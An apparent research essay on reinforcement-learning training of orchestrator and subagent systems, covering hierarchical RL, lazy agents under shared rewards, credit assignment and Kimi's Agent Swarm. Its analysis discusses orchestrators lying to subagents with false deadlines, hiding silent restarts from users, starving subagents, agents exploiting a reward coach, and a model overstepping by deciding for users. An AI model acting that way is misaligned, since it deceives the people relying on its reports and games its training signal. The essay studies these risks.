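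When the worker can't yet reach a goal but could learn to, the manager's estimate becomes a weighted average. Suppose $H$ is 10, the ordinary records alone give a value of −3, and one record in five comes from a failed test. The estimate is then 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−10) = −4.4. The manager becomes less likely to choose the goal but doesn't rule it out, so the worker still gets chances to improve.

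Without testing, managers always learned to set goals that their workers couldn't reach. Penalizing every missed goal, including those missed because of random exploration, also made performance worse. Levy and colleagues think the penalties made managers too cautious, because nearby goals are easier to reach when some of the worker's actions are random.

Levy and colleagues' full method outperformed HIRO on three simulated robotics tasks. But *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that HIRO's way of rewriting goals outperformed theirs in a U-shaped maze, so neither is clearly better.

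Developers could test delegation messages in a similar way. On a sample of tasks, they could check whether a capable subagent can do the work with the context and tools provided, and penalize the orchestrator if the subagent can't. This would discourage orchestrators from setting impossible tasks. But an orchestrator penalized for every failure might learn to delegate only trivial work, which would be a form of starving.

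### Is an unreachable goal a lie?

Suppose a manager tells a worker to move a robot to a point behind a wall that it can't reach, because running towards the wall brings the robot closer to a door. The manager isn't plainly lying, because coordinates aren't a claim about the world. Similarly, an orchestrator that tells a subagent to aim to finish in ten minutes is setting a target, whereas telling it that the system will shut down in ten minutes is a claim that can be false.

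Dayan and Hinton describe an order's meaning to the worker as the way it influences the worker's choices. If that is all an order means, it can be unhelpful or impossible to carry out, but it can't be false. A language model, by contrast, has learned what "ten minutes left" means before it works for the orchestrator, so the statement can be false whether or not it improves the result.

An orchestrator can still mislead a subagent by omission when it gives an impossible order. If it has reason to think that a file doesn't exist but tells a subagent to find it anyway, it withholds a fact the subagent needs. The subagent might then keep searching when it should report a problem. The workers in Levy and colleagues' experiments couldn't report problems, but they had a limited number of attempts.

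The managers in those experiments overvalued distant goals because they had no evidence about them, and performance suffered. An orchestrator could make the same mistake without any tendency to deceive. The experiments also don't show managers learning that impossible orders are useful.

### The same problems in language models

*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the option-critic stopping rule to language models that use only some of their internal sub-networks, called experts, for each token. This has little to do with how an agent treats other agents, since the experts are parts of one model.

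In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as both manager and worker. At each turn, the model decides whether to keep or switch its subgoal, writes the subgoal down, and takes an action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it away, for example, its first subgoal might be to find the cup. Training compares the expected reward from switching subgoals with that from keeping the current one, much as option-critic does.

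With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER completed 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and 83.3% in WebShop, a simulated online store. The model switched subgoals more often early in training, then learned to keep them for several turns. Peng and colleagues concluded that outcome-only rewards can produce useful planning without either kind of collapse.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from training a 0.6-billion-parameter model with HiPER. By the end of training, the model was replacing a subgoal after just one turn on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. Its best versions still completed an average of 83.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The difference from Peng and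 colleagues' result may be due to the model's size or to the settings, since Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues set two of HiPER's penalties on keeping subgoals to zero.

They then subtracted 0.1 from the advantage whenever the model replaced a subgoal after one turn or kept one that had already lasted eight turns or more. This discourages both premature switching and sticking with a failing plan, whereas a deliberation cost discourages only switching. In ALFWorld, the share of turns with a premature switch fell to 7% and success rose from 83.3% to 91.4%. In WebShop, the share fell to 15% and success rose from 61.4% to 69.3%. Each average comes from only three training runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A moderate penalty worked best, as in the Atari games. Raising it to 0.4 in ALFWorld cut premature switching to 2%, but success was only 87.5%.

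Frequent switching here is at most a weak analogue of starving, because the model drops its own plan rather than another agent. The model also writes down every decision to switch, so the switch is not a silent restart.

In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model acts as the manager and chooses subgoals, and a separate worker policy carries them out. The worker stops when it succeeds or reaches a fixed step limit. The manager therefore can't cut a worker off early or leave it running indefinitely, so the system can't show whether a manager would learn to do either.

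## Idle teammates under a shared reward

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, many workers earned their own reward for reaching goals set by a manager. When every agent receives the team's reward instead, a lazy agent can do nothing and still receive the same reward as its teammates. A lazy subagent can be hard to tell from one starved of work, because in both cases the trace shows the orchestrator doing nearly everything itself. The experiments below trained agents mostly on outcomes, and their results are mainly about starved subagents.

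### How a teammate learns to do nothing

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained pairs of agents on simple grid games and gave each pair a single score. When one learner controlled both agents, it could end up with one active and the other idle. Once the first agent has learned something useful, the second agent's exploration gets in the way and lowers the shared score, so training discourages the second agent from doing anything.

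They compare this to a two-player soccer team rewarded for goals. Suppose the better player scores with 30% of shots and the weaker one with 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team loses 0.2 goals on average, so that player learns not to shoot. Passing is the better choice at that moment, but it hurts the team later because a player who never shoots doesn't get better at shooting.

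Training each agent separately on the team's score causes a different problem. An agent can receive points that a teammate earned out of its sight, and it then learns to repeat whatever it happened to be doing. Sunehag and colleagues' solution was to split the team's expected future reward into a sum:

$$Q_{\text{team}} \approx Q_1 + Q_2$$

Each agent's term in the sum depends only on what that agent has seen and done, but training compares only the sum with the team's score. In a game called Fetch, the pair earned 3 points for picking up an item and 5 for delivering it. Each agent's term came to predict that agent's own deliveries, although the reward did not identify which agent had earned it.

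This method clearly outperformed both alternatives across seven tasks. But in a version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy unless the two agents shared weights. Sharing weights means that both agents learn whatever either one learns.

Another of their games, Checkers, shows why an agent's own points can be a poor measure of its value. One agent earns 10 points for each apple and loses 10 for each lemon, while the other gains or loses only 1. A wall of lemons blocks the apples. The best plan is for the second agent to eat the lemons in the way and leave the apples to its teammate. An orchestrator that judged agents by their own points would drop the second agent, even though the team needs it to reach a high score.

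### Blank replies from a reasoning agent

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits mathematical reasoning between two language-model agents. A planning agent decides what to do next and a reasoning agent carries it out, so the planner resembles an orchestrator with one subagent. In the multi-turn version, both agents use the same weights and differ only in their prompts. Training gives every turn the same advantage, based on the final answer.

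Wan and colleagues anticipated that the planner might do all the work, so in the version where it speaks only once, they penalized it for writing an answer in the format reserved for final answers. A 1-billion-parameter planner that could break a problem into parts, rewrite it or add nothing soon settled on adding nothing, which avoided penalties for bad formatting. An 8-billion-parameter planner learned to vary its help with the difficulty of the problem. With some settings, the version with several turns also began producing empty replies after a few turns.

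Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that in such conversations ReMA's reasoning agent often left its replies blank, or just summarized or copied what the planner had written. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the survey of multi-agent training.)

In one example, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L appears twice but missed that E does too, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent sent an empty reply. The planner then declared the work finished, and the reasoning agent answered 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260.

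Zhang and colleagues measured how much each agent matters by blocking the model's attention to one step of the conversation and comparing its predictions for the next step with and without the block. They measured the difference as KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions are identical. They compared three conditions on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Condition | Reasoning agent's influence | Problems solved |
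|---|---|---|
| No ReMA training | Substantial, as is the planner's | 75.0% |
| ReMA training | Much lower than the planner's | 74.4% |
| ReMA training, with prompts against trivial replies | Closer to the planner's, but below the untrained level | 75.6% |

The differences in accuracy mean little, since each score has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The influence results are more informative. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. But influence doesn't measure usefulness, because a confident mistake can change the next step far more than a careful check that confirms the planner's answer.

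### A training formula that favors short conversations

Sharing a reward doesn't by itself explain why the reasoning agent went quiet, since a blank reply can lead the whole team to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the conversation:

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns, $g_t$ is how strongly turn $t$ changes the model, and $Z_t$ is what that turn would contribute without the division by $T$. Suppose a two-turn conversation and a four-turn one both reach the right answer, each with an advantage of +1. If their turns are otherwise alike, each turn counts for 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/4 in the long one, so training reinforces each turn's choices twice as strongly in the short one. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied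 replies had fewer turns on average, so this bias favored them.

When both conversations fail, Zhang and colleagues' formula implies a larger penalty for the shorter one, although they claim it receives the smaller penalty. With an advantage of −1, each turn counts for −1/2 in the short conversation and −1/4 in the long one. The bias therefore gives short conversations a larger reward when they succeed and a larger penalty when they fail, so it can't fully explain the laziness. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

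### Rewarding influence and restarts

Zhang and colleagues' full remedy, called Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two terms to the advantage of each step:

$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.1\,C + 0.1\,R$$

$C$ is meant to reward steps that influence what comes next. A single conversation gives a noisy estimate of influence, so the algorithm groups steps from many attempts that express nearly the same idea and averages their scores.

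$R$ rewards useful restarts. When agents are more active, their conversations get longer, and the reasoning agent can get stuck on its own earlier mistakes. Dr. MAMR lets the reasoning agent write a restart marker to discard its previous replies and begin again from the planner's instructions. To judge the restart, the algorithm hides the discarded replies and checks whether the final answer becomes more or less probable. If the answer is right, the restart gets +1 when the answer becomes more probable and −1 when it becomes less probable. If the answer is wrong, the signs are reversed.

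The untrained model rarely restarted on its own, so the reward would have had few restarts to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues therefore first trained it on example conversations into which another model had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of the same family of models.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
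|---|---|---|---|
| Two roles, prompting only | 30.6% | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| One agent, trained on outcomes | 45.7% | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| ReMA | 42.6% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Dr. MAMR | 48.1% | 58.4% | 62.5% |

ReMA did worse than a single trained agent at every model size, while Dr. MAMR did better. Training was also more stable with Dr. MAMR. The 7-billion-parameter model's reward fell to zero after 150 steps of ReMA training but did not collapse under Dr. MAMR, where both agents' influence grew.

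All three changes seem to help. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.3% with the full method. It scored 50.6% without restarts, 47.9% with the division by turns put back, and 45.3% without the influence term.

When an agent in Dr. MAMR restarts, it discards its own work and the marker records this in the conversation, so these are not silent restarts in the sense used here. The reward shows that training can target the decision to restart, but the agent gets no reward for telling the user.

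### Did the planner starve its partner?

In the ELLIPSE example, the planner did the whole calculation first and asked the reasoning agent for nothing. ReMA's prompt told the reasoning agent to follow the instruction it was given, so a blank reply was fairly natural. This fits the definition of starving, since the reasoning agent got too little work to show what it could do. After Dr. MAMR training, the planner asked which letters repeat, and the reasoning agent found both pairs and calculated 1,260.

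Other conversations look more like withdrawal, because the reasoning agent copies the planner's text when it could have checked it. The two habits can also reinforce each other. If the reasoning agent often returns blanks, the planner does better by solving the problem itself, which leaves the reasoning agent even less to do.

The third condition in the influence experiment can't separate these explanations, because Zhang and colleagues changed both agents' prompts, telling the planner to leave the final calculation to its partner and the reasoning agent never to reply with a blank. A cleaner test would give the trained planner's messages to an untrained reasoning agent. If that agent did useful work, the trained one had stopped doing work that was available to it, but if it had nothing to do either, the planner was leaving its partner no work.

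Even that test would not show which agent was responsible, because ReMA's agents share weights and every update changes both. The reasoning agent was also not especially costly, and nothing indicates that the planner was responding to earlier failures. ReMA is therefore good evidence that outcome training can destroy a division of labor, but weak evidence that orchestrators learn to punish failing subagents.

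### What is a subagent's contribution worth?

Suppose an orchestrator succeeds half the time alone and 70% of the time with a subagent, while the subagent never succeeds alone. Under a shared reward, each receives 0.7 on average. The difference reward asks how much worse the team would do without a given agent:

$$D_i = v(\text{team}) - v(\text{team without } i)$$

Here $v$ is a team's chance of success. The subagent's difference reward is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The orchestrator's is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, so the two add up to 0.9, which is more than the team's 0.7.

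Shapley credit divides the team's whole reward among the agents. Each agent's share is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the agents could join. The subagent adds 0 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so its share is 0.1. The orchestrator adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.7 if it joins second, so its share is 0.6.

An orchestrator that uses the wrong measure could drop a useful subagent. Suppose a subagent raises the team's average reward by 0.2 and uses resources worth 0.15 in the same units. It is worth using, but its Shapley share is only 0.1, and comparing that share with the resources it uses would suggest dropping it. The difference reward, which is 0.2, gives the right answer here because the question is whether to use the subagent at all.

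The difference reward can also mislead when agents duplicate each other. If either of two subagents is enough to raise success to 70%, removing just one changes nothing, so each has a difference reward of zero. Shapley credit gives each of them about 0.03. The team would still lose 0.2 if both were dropped, so the orchestrator should drop one and then measure again.

In practice, someone has to estimate these chances. In the two-agent example, about 46 runs with the subagent and 46 without would make the gap twice its standard error. Doing that many runs is feasible for one subagent on one kind of task, but much harder for hundreds of subagents on tasks that rarely repeat.

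COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, compares an agent's action with what the agent would usually do while its teammates' actions stay the same:

$$A_i = Q(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, Q(a_i', a_{-i})$$

$Q$ is the team's expected reward, $a_i$ is the agent's action, $a_{-i}$ is everyone else's actions, and $\pi_i(a_i')$ is the probability that the agent would have chosen $a_i'$. Suppose the subagent works 80% of the time and otherwise sends a blank, and the team's expected reward is 0.7 when it works and 0.5 when it doesn't. Its baseline is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. Working gets an advantage of +0.04, and a blank gets −0.16 even when the team succeeds without the subagent's help.

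This discourages laziness only while the agent still works sometimes. If it always sends a blank, the baseline is 0.5, the blank's advantage is zero, and training has no working attempts to reinforce. A completely idle agent therefore also needs some forced exploration.

### Credit in teams of language models

*Dr. MAS* (2026) modifies group relative policy optimisation by calculating the mean and standard deviation of the rewards separately for each agent:

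$$A_{i,k} = \frac{R_i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation for agent $k$. Suppose the orchestrator calls one subagent only on hard tasks, which the team completes 20% of the time, while the average across all agents in the batch is 50%. Subtracting the batch average would give that subagent an average advantage of −0.3 before scaling, even if it did its job well. Subtracting the subagent's own average instead would make its average advantage zero.

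In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, using a separate average for each agent made training more stable than using one average for all of them. When all agents shared one model, *Dr. MAS* also outscored another method, Stronger-MAS, by 54.8% to 50.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 39.4% to 35.2% on the 2025 exam, and 59.3% to 56.8% on OlympiadBench. But the scaling does not measure how much each agent contributed. If an agent that contributes little and one that contributes a lot take part in exactly the same attempts, they have the same average and get the same advantage.

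Another method, SHARP, tries to measure contributions directly by estimating Shapley credit for each agent, and it also rewards good tool use. According to Zhang's survey, this estimate assumes a fixed set of agents, whereas an orchestrator can create new ones as it works. The estimate also requires many samples.

C3 assigns credit to individual messages by replacing each one with alternatives in the same context and comparing the outcomes. This suits delegation, where one clear warning can save a long run. Of the 84 entries in Zhang's survey, only C3 explicitly estimated a message's credit this way. It requires more computation as the number of messages or the number of alternatives per message grows.

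Zhang observes that methods that add many reward terms, such as SHARP, typically report smaller gains over their own baselines than simpler methods such as Dr. MAS. The experiments differ too much to show which kind works better.

Another approach is to have a language model judge which agent was at fault. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) trains teams with a "coach" that scores every action from 0 to 10, based on the agent's role, inputs and tool results. If an agent can't find a file that an earlier agent should have saved, the coach lowers the earlier agent's score. A similar coach could give an orchestrator a low score for an impossible assignment, although the teams in this paper worked in a fixed order and had no orchestrator.

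The training raised scores on AIME problems by 5.0 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The success rate on data-analysis tasks rose by 16.7 points, but the coach then began giving higher scores to tasks that involved predicting a number than to tasks that involved choosing a category. With further training, success on the category tasks fell from 56.2% back to its starting level of 43.8%, while success on the number tasks stayed at 87.5%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference, though they tested only six tasks.

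### What outcomes can't reveal about starting a subagent

Zhang argues informally in the survey that a single decision's contribution gets harder to detect as runs get longer, but gives no formula for how fast this happens.

Suppose the decisions in a run contribute equally and together raise the chance of success by 0.2, from a base of about one half. With 10 decisions, each contributes 0.02, and its effect reaches twice its standard error after about 5,000 attempts with the decision and 5,000 without it. With 100 decisions, each contributes 0.002, and about 500,000 attempts of each kind are needed. Most academic methods in the survey trained on runs of at most about 100 decisions, while industrial systems report thousands of steps. Zhang therefore warns that the published results may overstate how well credit assignment works at industrial scale.

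The other observation is that outcomes alone can't show what starting a subagent was worth. To find out, one would need to compare the same situation with and without the subagent:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid G_{\le t}, \text{start}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid G_{\le t}, \text{don't start}]$$

$G_{\le t}$ is everything in the orchestration trace up to the decision, and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the average reward that follows. Each run takes only one of the two branches.

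Comparing average success with and without subagents can mislead when the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an orchestrator completes 90% of easy tasks alone. It completes 20% of hard tasks alone and 50% with a subagent, so it starts subagents only for hard tasks. Its average success rate is then 50% with subagents and 90% without, even though subagents raise success on hard tasks by 30 percentage points. An orchestrator that learned from these averages would wrongly cut back on subagents.

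Zhang allows for an exception when the records cover both branches. Group relative policy optimisation sometimes provides such records, because it makes several attempts at each task and some may start a subagent while others don't. This works best for the first decision, when every attempt is still in the same situation. Later, the attempts have diverged, and an orchestrator that has stopped using subagents no longer produces any attempts that include them. Developers could save the state of a run and occasionally force the opposite choice from the same point. They can also avoid dividing credit among learning agents by freezing the subagents, as Moonshot AI does, but they still need a way to estimate the value of starting one. Decisions to stop are even less studied, and the survey found no method that explicitly trained them.

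### Better credit can reward better lies

More accurate credit assignment would help prevent orchestrators from neglecting subagents unfairly. It could show that a costly subagent contributes enough to justify its cost, that a specialist has a low success rate because its tasks are hard, or that a failure began with the orchestrator's instructions. It could also stop a lazy subagent from being rewarded for its teammates' work. But it would still support an orchestrator's decision to drop a subagent that contributes less than it costs.

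However, accurate credit can make deception easier to learn. In the earlier example, a false deadline raises a subagent's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55. Under an outcome-only reward, that benefit is hard to detect among everything else that affects a run. A method like C3 would compare the false deadline with a truthful message in the same context and, given enough samples, credit the lie with the full 0.05 increase.

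Better credit assignment also wouldn't reward reporting a restart or cleanly stopping a subagent. To discourage lies and silent restarts, developers would have to change what they reward. A coach that sees an orchestrator's inputs could mark down any delegation message that contradicts them, but the orchestrator might then learn which false statements the coach tends to miss.

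## Kimi's Agent Swarm: an orchestrator trained with frozen subagents

Credit assignment is easier when only one agent is learning. Moonshot AI trained only the orchestrator in the Kimi K2.5 version of Agent Swarm, as described in its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The orchestrator learned from task results, but for part of its training it also earned rewards for starting subagents and for having them finish. The evidence is mainly about starving, because Moonshot AI has published almost nothing about how the orchestrator treats subagents that fail.

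### Subagents as part of the environment

Moonshot AI's method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), updates only the orchestrator's weights. The subagents run on fixed copies of the model saved partway through training, and the algorithm doesn't optimize their steps. The orchestrator treats a subagent's output as an observation, like the contents of a web page.

Moonshot AI gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. The first is credit assignment, since a final answer can be correct even if some subagents did badly, or wrong even if some did well. The second is stability. If the subagents kept changing, what the orchestrator had learned about them would go out of date, as happened to the managers in HIRO. To save computing power, Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator with small subagents first and larger ones later.

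Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page, compares training only the orchestrator to training a football coach while the players stay the same. According to the page, all credit and responsibility then clearly belong to the coach's decisions. This is true in the sense that only the orchestrator learns, but a frozen subagent can still fail through bad luck or because its task was too hard, and the final score doesn't show which.

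Because Kimi's subagents are frozen, they can't learn to do less work, as the reasoning agent in ReMA may have done when it sent blank replies. If Kimi's subagents contributed less as training went on, the cause would be the orchestrator's choices.

Freezing the subagents also removes a protection against lies. If the orchestrator often sets false deadlines, a frozen subagent can't learn during training to distrust them, so a false deadline that works once should keep working. There is no evidence that K2.5's orchestrator wrote false deadlines.

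The orchestrator might also have kept behavior that suited small subagents after the change to larger ones. For example, if it learned that small subagents fail at long tasks, it might have kept giving short tasks to the larger ones. Moonshot AI doesn't report whether this happened.

### Two temporary rewards

The PARL reward has three parts:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

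Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards starting subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the rate at which subagents complete their subtasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much $r_{\text{parallel}}$ and $r_{\text{finish}}$ count.

The reward for starting subagents is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator ends up doing all the work itself. Kimi's launch post for K2.5 calls this a common failure. One likely cause is that an orchestrator delegates badly at first, so its early attempts with subagents score worse than its attempts alone. Training then discourages delegation before the orchestrator has learned to do it well.

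Serial collapse starves every subagent at once, so it is evidence that training on results can lead to starving. But it can happen even when no subagent is failing or too costly. Moonshot AI hasn't published a training run without $r_{\text{parallel}}$, so it is unclear how often the collapse would occur without that term.

Rewarding the orchestrator for starting subagents creates the opposite problem, spurious parallelism, in which it starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. For example, it could earn the reward by sending 50 subagents to look up the same date. These subagents also get too little work to show what they can do.

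Moonshot AI added $r_{\text{finish}}$ to counter this. The term clearly discourages impossible subtasks. It's less obvious that it discourages pointless ones, because trivial subtasks are the easiest to finish, and all 50 subagents would probably find the date.

Rewarding the finish rate can also discourage the orchestrator from assigning hard subtasks. Suppose $\lambda_2$ is 0.3 and two of three subagents finish, which adds 0.2 to the reward. If the orchestrator had assigned only the two subtasks that were finished, the term would have added 0.3. The reward for starting subagents encourages it to assign more subtasks, and which effect is stronger depends on weights that Moonshot AI hasn't disclosed.

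During training, Moonshot AI gradually reduces the weights on both extra rewards to zero so that the final orchestrator optimizes for the task result. Once they reach zero, a subagent's unfinished work affects the reward only if it affects that result. The reward gives the orchestrator a reason to let a subagent finish if it is about to find the answer, but not if it would only confirm an answer the team already has or check something the grader ignores. The orchestrator may keep some habits from earlier in training, but the extra rewards no longer reinforce them.

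The protection that the task result provides depends on the grading. WideSearch, a benchmark that asks agents to collect large amounts of information, uses item F1, which combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the team found. If a dropped subagent would have supplied 10 of the 100 correct items, an otherwise perfect score falls to about 0.95. On a question with a single answer, dropping a subagent doesn't lower the score if another one finds the answer. Moonshot AI hasn't said how it graded the search tasks used in training.

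### Small costs and token budgets

K2.5's training algorithm subtracts the average reward for the same problem from each attempt's reward. Unlike standard group relative policy optimisation, it doesn't then divide by the standard deviation, which reduces the penalty for honest reporting. In the earlier example, one of four correct attempts includes a short report of a restart. If the report lowers that attempt's reward by 0.01, its advantage is −0.0075, compared with −1.73 under the standard method.

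Moonshot AI also describes Toggle, a training method that makes its models use fewer tokens. Training alternates between ordinary phases and phases with a token budget. In a budget phase, a correct response that exceeds the budget gets no reward, but this rule applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. On an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25–30% with little effect on performance.

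PARL builds on the same algorithms, but Moonshot AI doesn't say whether the orchestrator had a token budget or whether its subagents' tokens counted towards one. If they did, a single subagent that used too many tokens could lose the team its whole reward, which would put strong pressure on the orchestrator to keep that subagent's token use very low.

### The slowest subagent sets the count

Moonshot AI limits the length of a run by counting critical steps, which measure how long the work takes when subagents run in parallel:

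$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( m_t + \max_i s_{i,t} \Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of critical steps in a run with $T$ stages. In stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $m_t$ steps, usually one, and subagent $i$ takes $s_{i,t}$ steps. Of the subagents in each stage, only the one that takes the most steps adds to the count.

If the orchestrator starts three subagents that take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 40 = 41 critical steps. The table compares this plan with three others.

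| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Run all three branches | 41 | 61 |
| Drop a 10-step branch | 41 | 51 |
| Drop the 40-step branch | 11 | 21 |
| Split the 40-step branch into four branches of 10 | 11 | 61 |

Moonshot AI introduced the measure to encourage plans like the last one, which does all the work in less time. But dropping the long branch reduces the count just as much, so only the task result gives the orchestrator a reason to split the branch instead. Sometimes the branch can't be split because each step depends on the one before.

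This discourages subagents that take many steps, but not ones that are expensive for other reasons. A hundred subagents that take 10 steps each still count as 11 critical steps, however many tokens they use. Steps also don't measure elapsed time. In Moonshot AI's evaluations, a step is a tool call or another interaction with the environment, so a subagent that waits ten minutes for one web page may use only one step.

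Critical steps are limited but don't appear in the reward formula, so a slow subagent lowers the reward only if the team runs short of steps. With a limit of 100, for example, an orchestrator could fit in two stages of 41 steps or nine stages of 11. If a slow subagent's branch raised the chance of success by 5 percentage points, but using the same steps for other searches raised it by 10, training would favor leaving the branch out. Leaving it out could be a good decision if the orchestrator tells the user what is missing, but the reward doesn't encourage the orchestrator to tell them. Moonshot AI hasn't published the limit it used in training or what happened to runs that reached it.

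### Can the orchestrator stop a subagent?

The orchestrator apparently can't cancel a subagent, check its progress or send it new instructions while it works. In the evaluation settings, Moonshot AI lists two tools for managing subagents, and neither can do any of these things. `create_subagent` takes a name and a system prompt that defines the subagent's role. `assign_task` gives a named subagent a task, and the subagent returns a single message when it is done. Moonshot AI doesn't list the training tools separately, but the critical-steps formula also counts each stage until the slowest subagent finishes, which is consistent with the orchestrator having the same limits in training.

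The orchestrator can therefore avoid a slow branch only before it starts, by not assigning the task or by making it smaller. Going from 41 critical steps to 11 would be a planning decision. It could involve starving a subagent of work, but not abandoning one that is already running. The orchestrator could still ignore a subagent's message.

A step limit stops subagents that run for too long. In the evaluations, each subagent could take up to 100 steps on WideSearch and BrowseComp, and 50 on Moonshot AI's in-house benchmark. Moonshot AI doesn't explain what the orchestrator receives when a subagent reaches the limit. If it receives only an error, the orchestrator can't distinguish a subagent that did 100 steps of useful work from one that made no progress.

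The tools let the orchestrator restart a task silently by assigning it again. On BrowseComp, this would use one of the orchestrator's own 15 steps. Moonshot AI says users can watch each subagent's progress and results during a run, so they might notice a second attempt, but someone who reads only the finished document would not.

The technical report gives one detailed example, in which the orchestrator analyzed 24 hours of video from the game *Black Myth: Wukong*. It started 32 subagents, one for each file, and told them what to look for and where to save their findings. It then confirmed that all the analysis files existed, read them, and started nine more subagents to cut clips for a web page. The orchestrator managed its subagents carefully, but the published excerpt shows none of them failing. It had also been given a file with instructions to use subagents for large videos, so its decision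 to delegate didn't come purely from training.

### Did the training work?

Accuracy on the training tasks and average parallelism both rose gradually during training. If the extra rewards had been the only reason to use subagents, parallelism should have fallen as those rewards faded. The rise suggests that delegating had become useful even without the extra rewards, although the published curves don't show when they faded.

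Moonshot AI also chose training tasks that favored delegation. Some involved searching many independent sources, while others involved several lines of reasoning or long documents and large downloads. The prompts didn't tell the model to work in parallel, but a single agent would have struggled to finish within the step limits. An orchestrator trained on tasks that one agent could easily handle might have stopped using subagents once the extra rewards were gone.

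The trained orchestrator outperformed a single K2.5 agent on all three benchmarks that Moonshot AI reports:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (item F1) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Much of the gain on BrowseComp may come from giving each subagent its own context. When a single agent could clear its history whenever its context filled up, it scored 74.9%, only 3.5 percentage points below the swarm. (The help page gives very different BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, without explaining why.)

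The swarm was also faster. On WideSearch, a single agent took 3 to 4.5 times as long to reach a given score, and the gap grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. The technical report describes this as a saving in execution time, whereas Kimi's launch post describes it as a saving in critical steps that also saves time. The post also reports that running time fell by 80% in internal tests.

None of these results shows that the swarm does less work. Moonshot AI warns that a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task. This is consistent with the training method, which limits how long the slowest subagent takes but may not limit the team's total usage.

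### Later versions

Kimi K2.6 followed in April 2026. In its announcement, Moonshot AI reports a swarm score of 86.3% on BrowseComp, up from 78.4%. A single agent that could clear its history improved slightly more, from 74.9% to 83.2%, so the swarm's gain probably came mostly from a better underlying model. Moonshot AI doesn't explain in the announcement how it trained the new orchestrator.

It does introduce Claw Groups, a research preview in which K2.6 coordinates people and agents running on other models. If an agent fails or stalls, K2.6 detects this and either reassigns the task or creates new subtasks. This is Moonshot AI's clearest statement about failing agents, but it leaves unclear whether the company trained this behavior or whether K2.6 tells the user about the failure. Agents in these groups can keep memories between tasks, so they might learn that a coordinator is unreliable,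 which an agent that sees only its delegation message can't do.

Kimi's post introducing Agent Swarm also promised direct communication between subagents and control over how many run at once. If the orchestrator could reduce that number during a run, it might need a way to stop subagents, which would make them easier to abandon.

Agent Swarm now runs on Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and Moonshot AI still describes the method as PARL with frozen subagents. K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp, according to Kimi's launch post, which gives no separate score for the swarm. With a million-token context window and without clearing its history, K3 still scored 90.4%, higher than K2.6's swarm. As models become able to hold more text at once, there may be less reason to use subagents for this kind of search.

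K3 may also have learned to coordinate in a different way. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI trained nine teacher models, then trained a single model to reproduce their abilities. If K3 learned delegation this way, it could have copied a teacher's way of delegating without being directly rewarded for it.

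In its K3 launch post, the company behind Kimi warns that the model can be too proactive. If a minor problem comes up or a request is unclear, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. The company recommends setting explicit limits in the prompt. A model with this tendency might replace a failing subagent without asking, though the warning doesn't mention subagents.

### Evidence that is still missing

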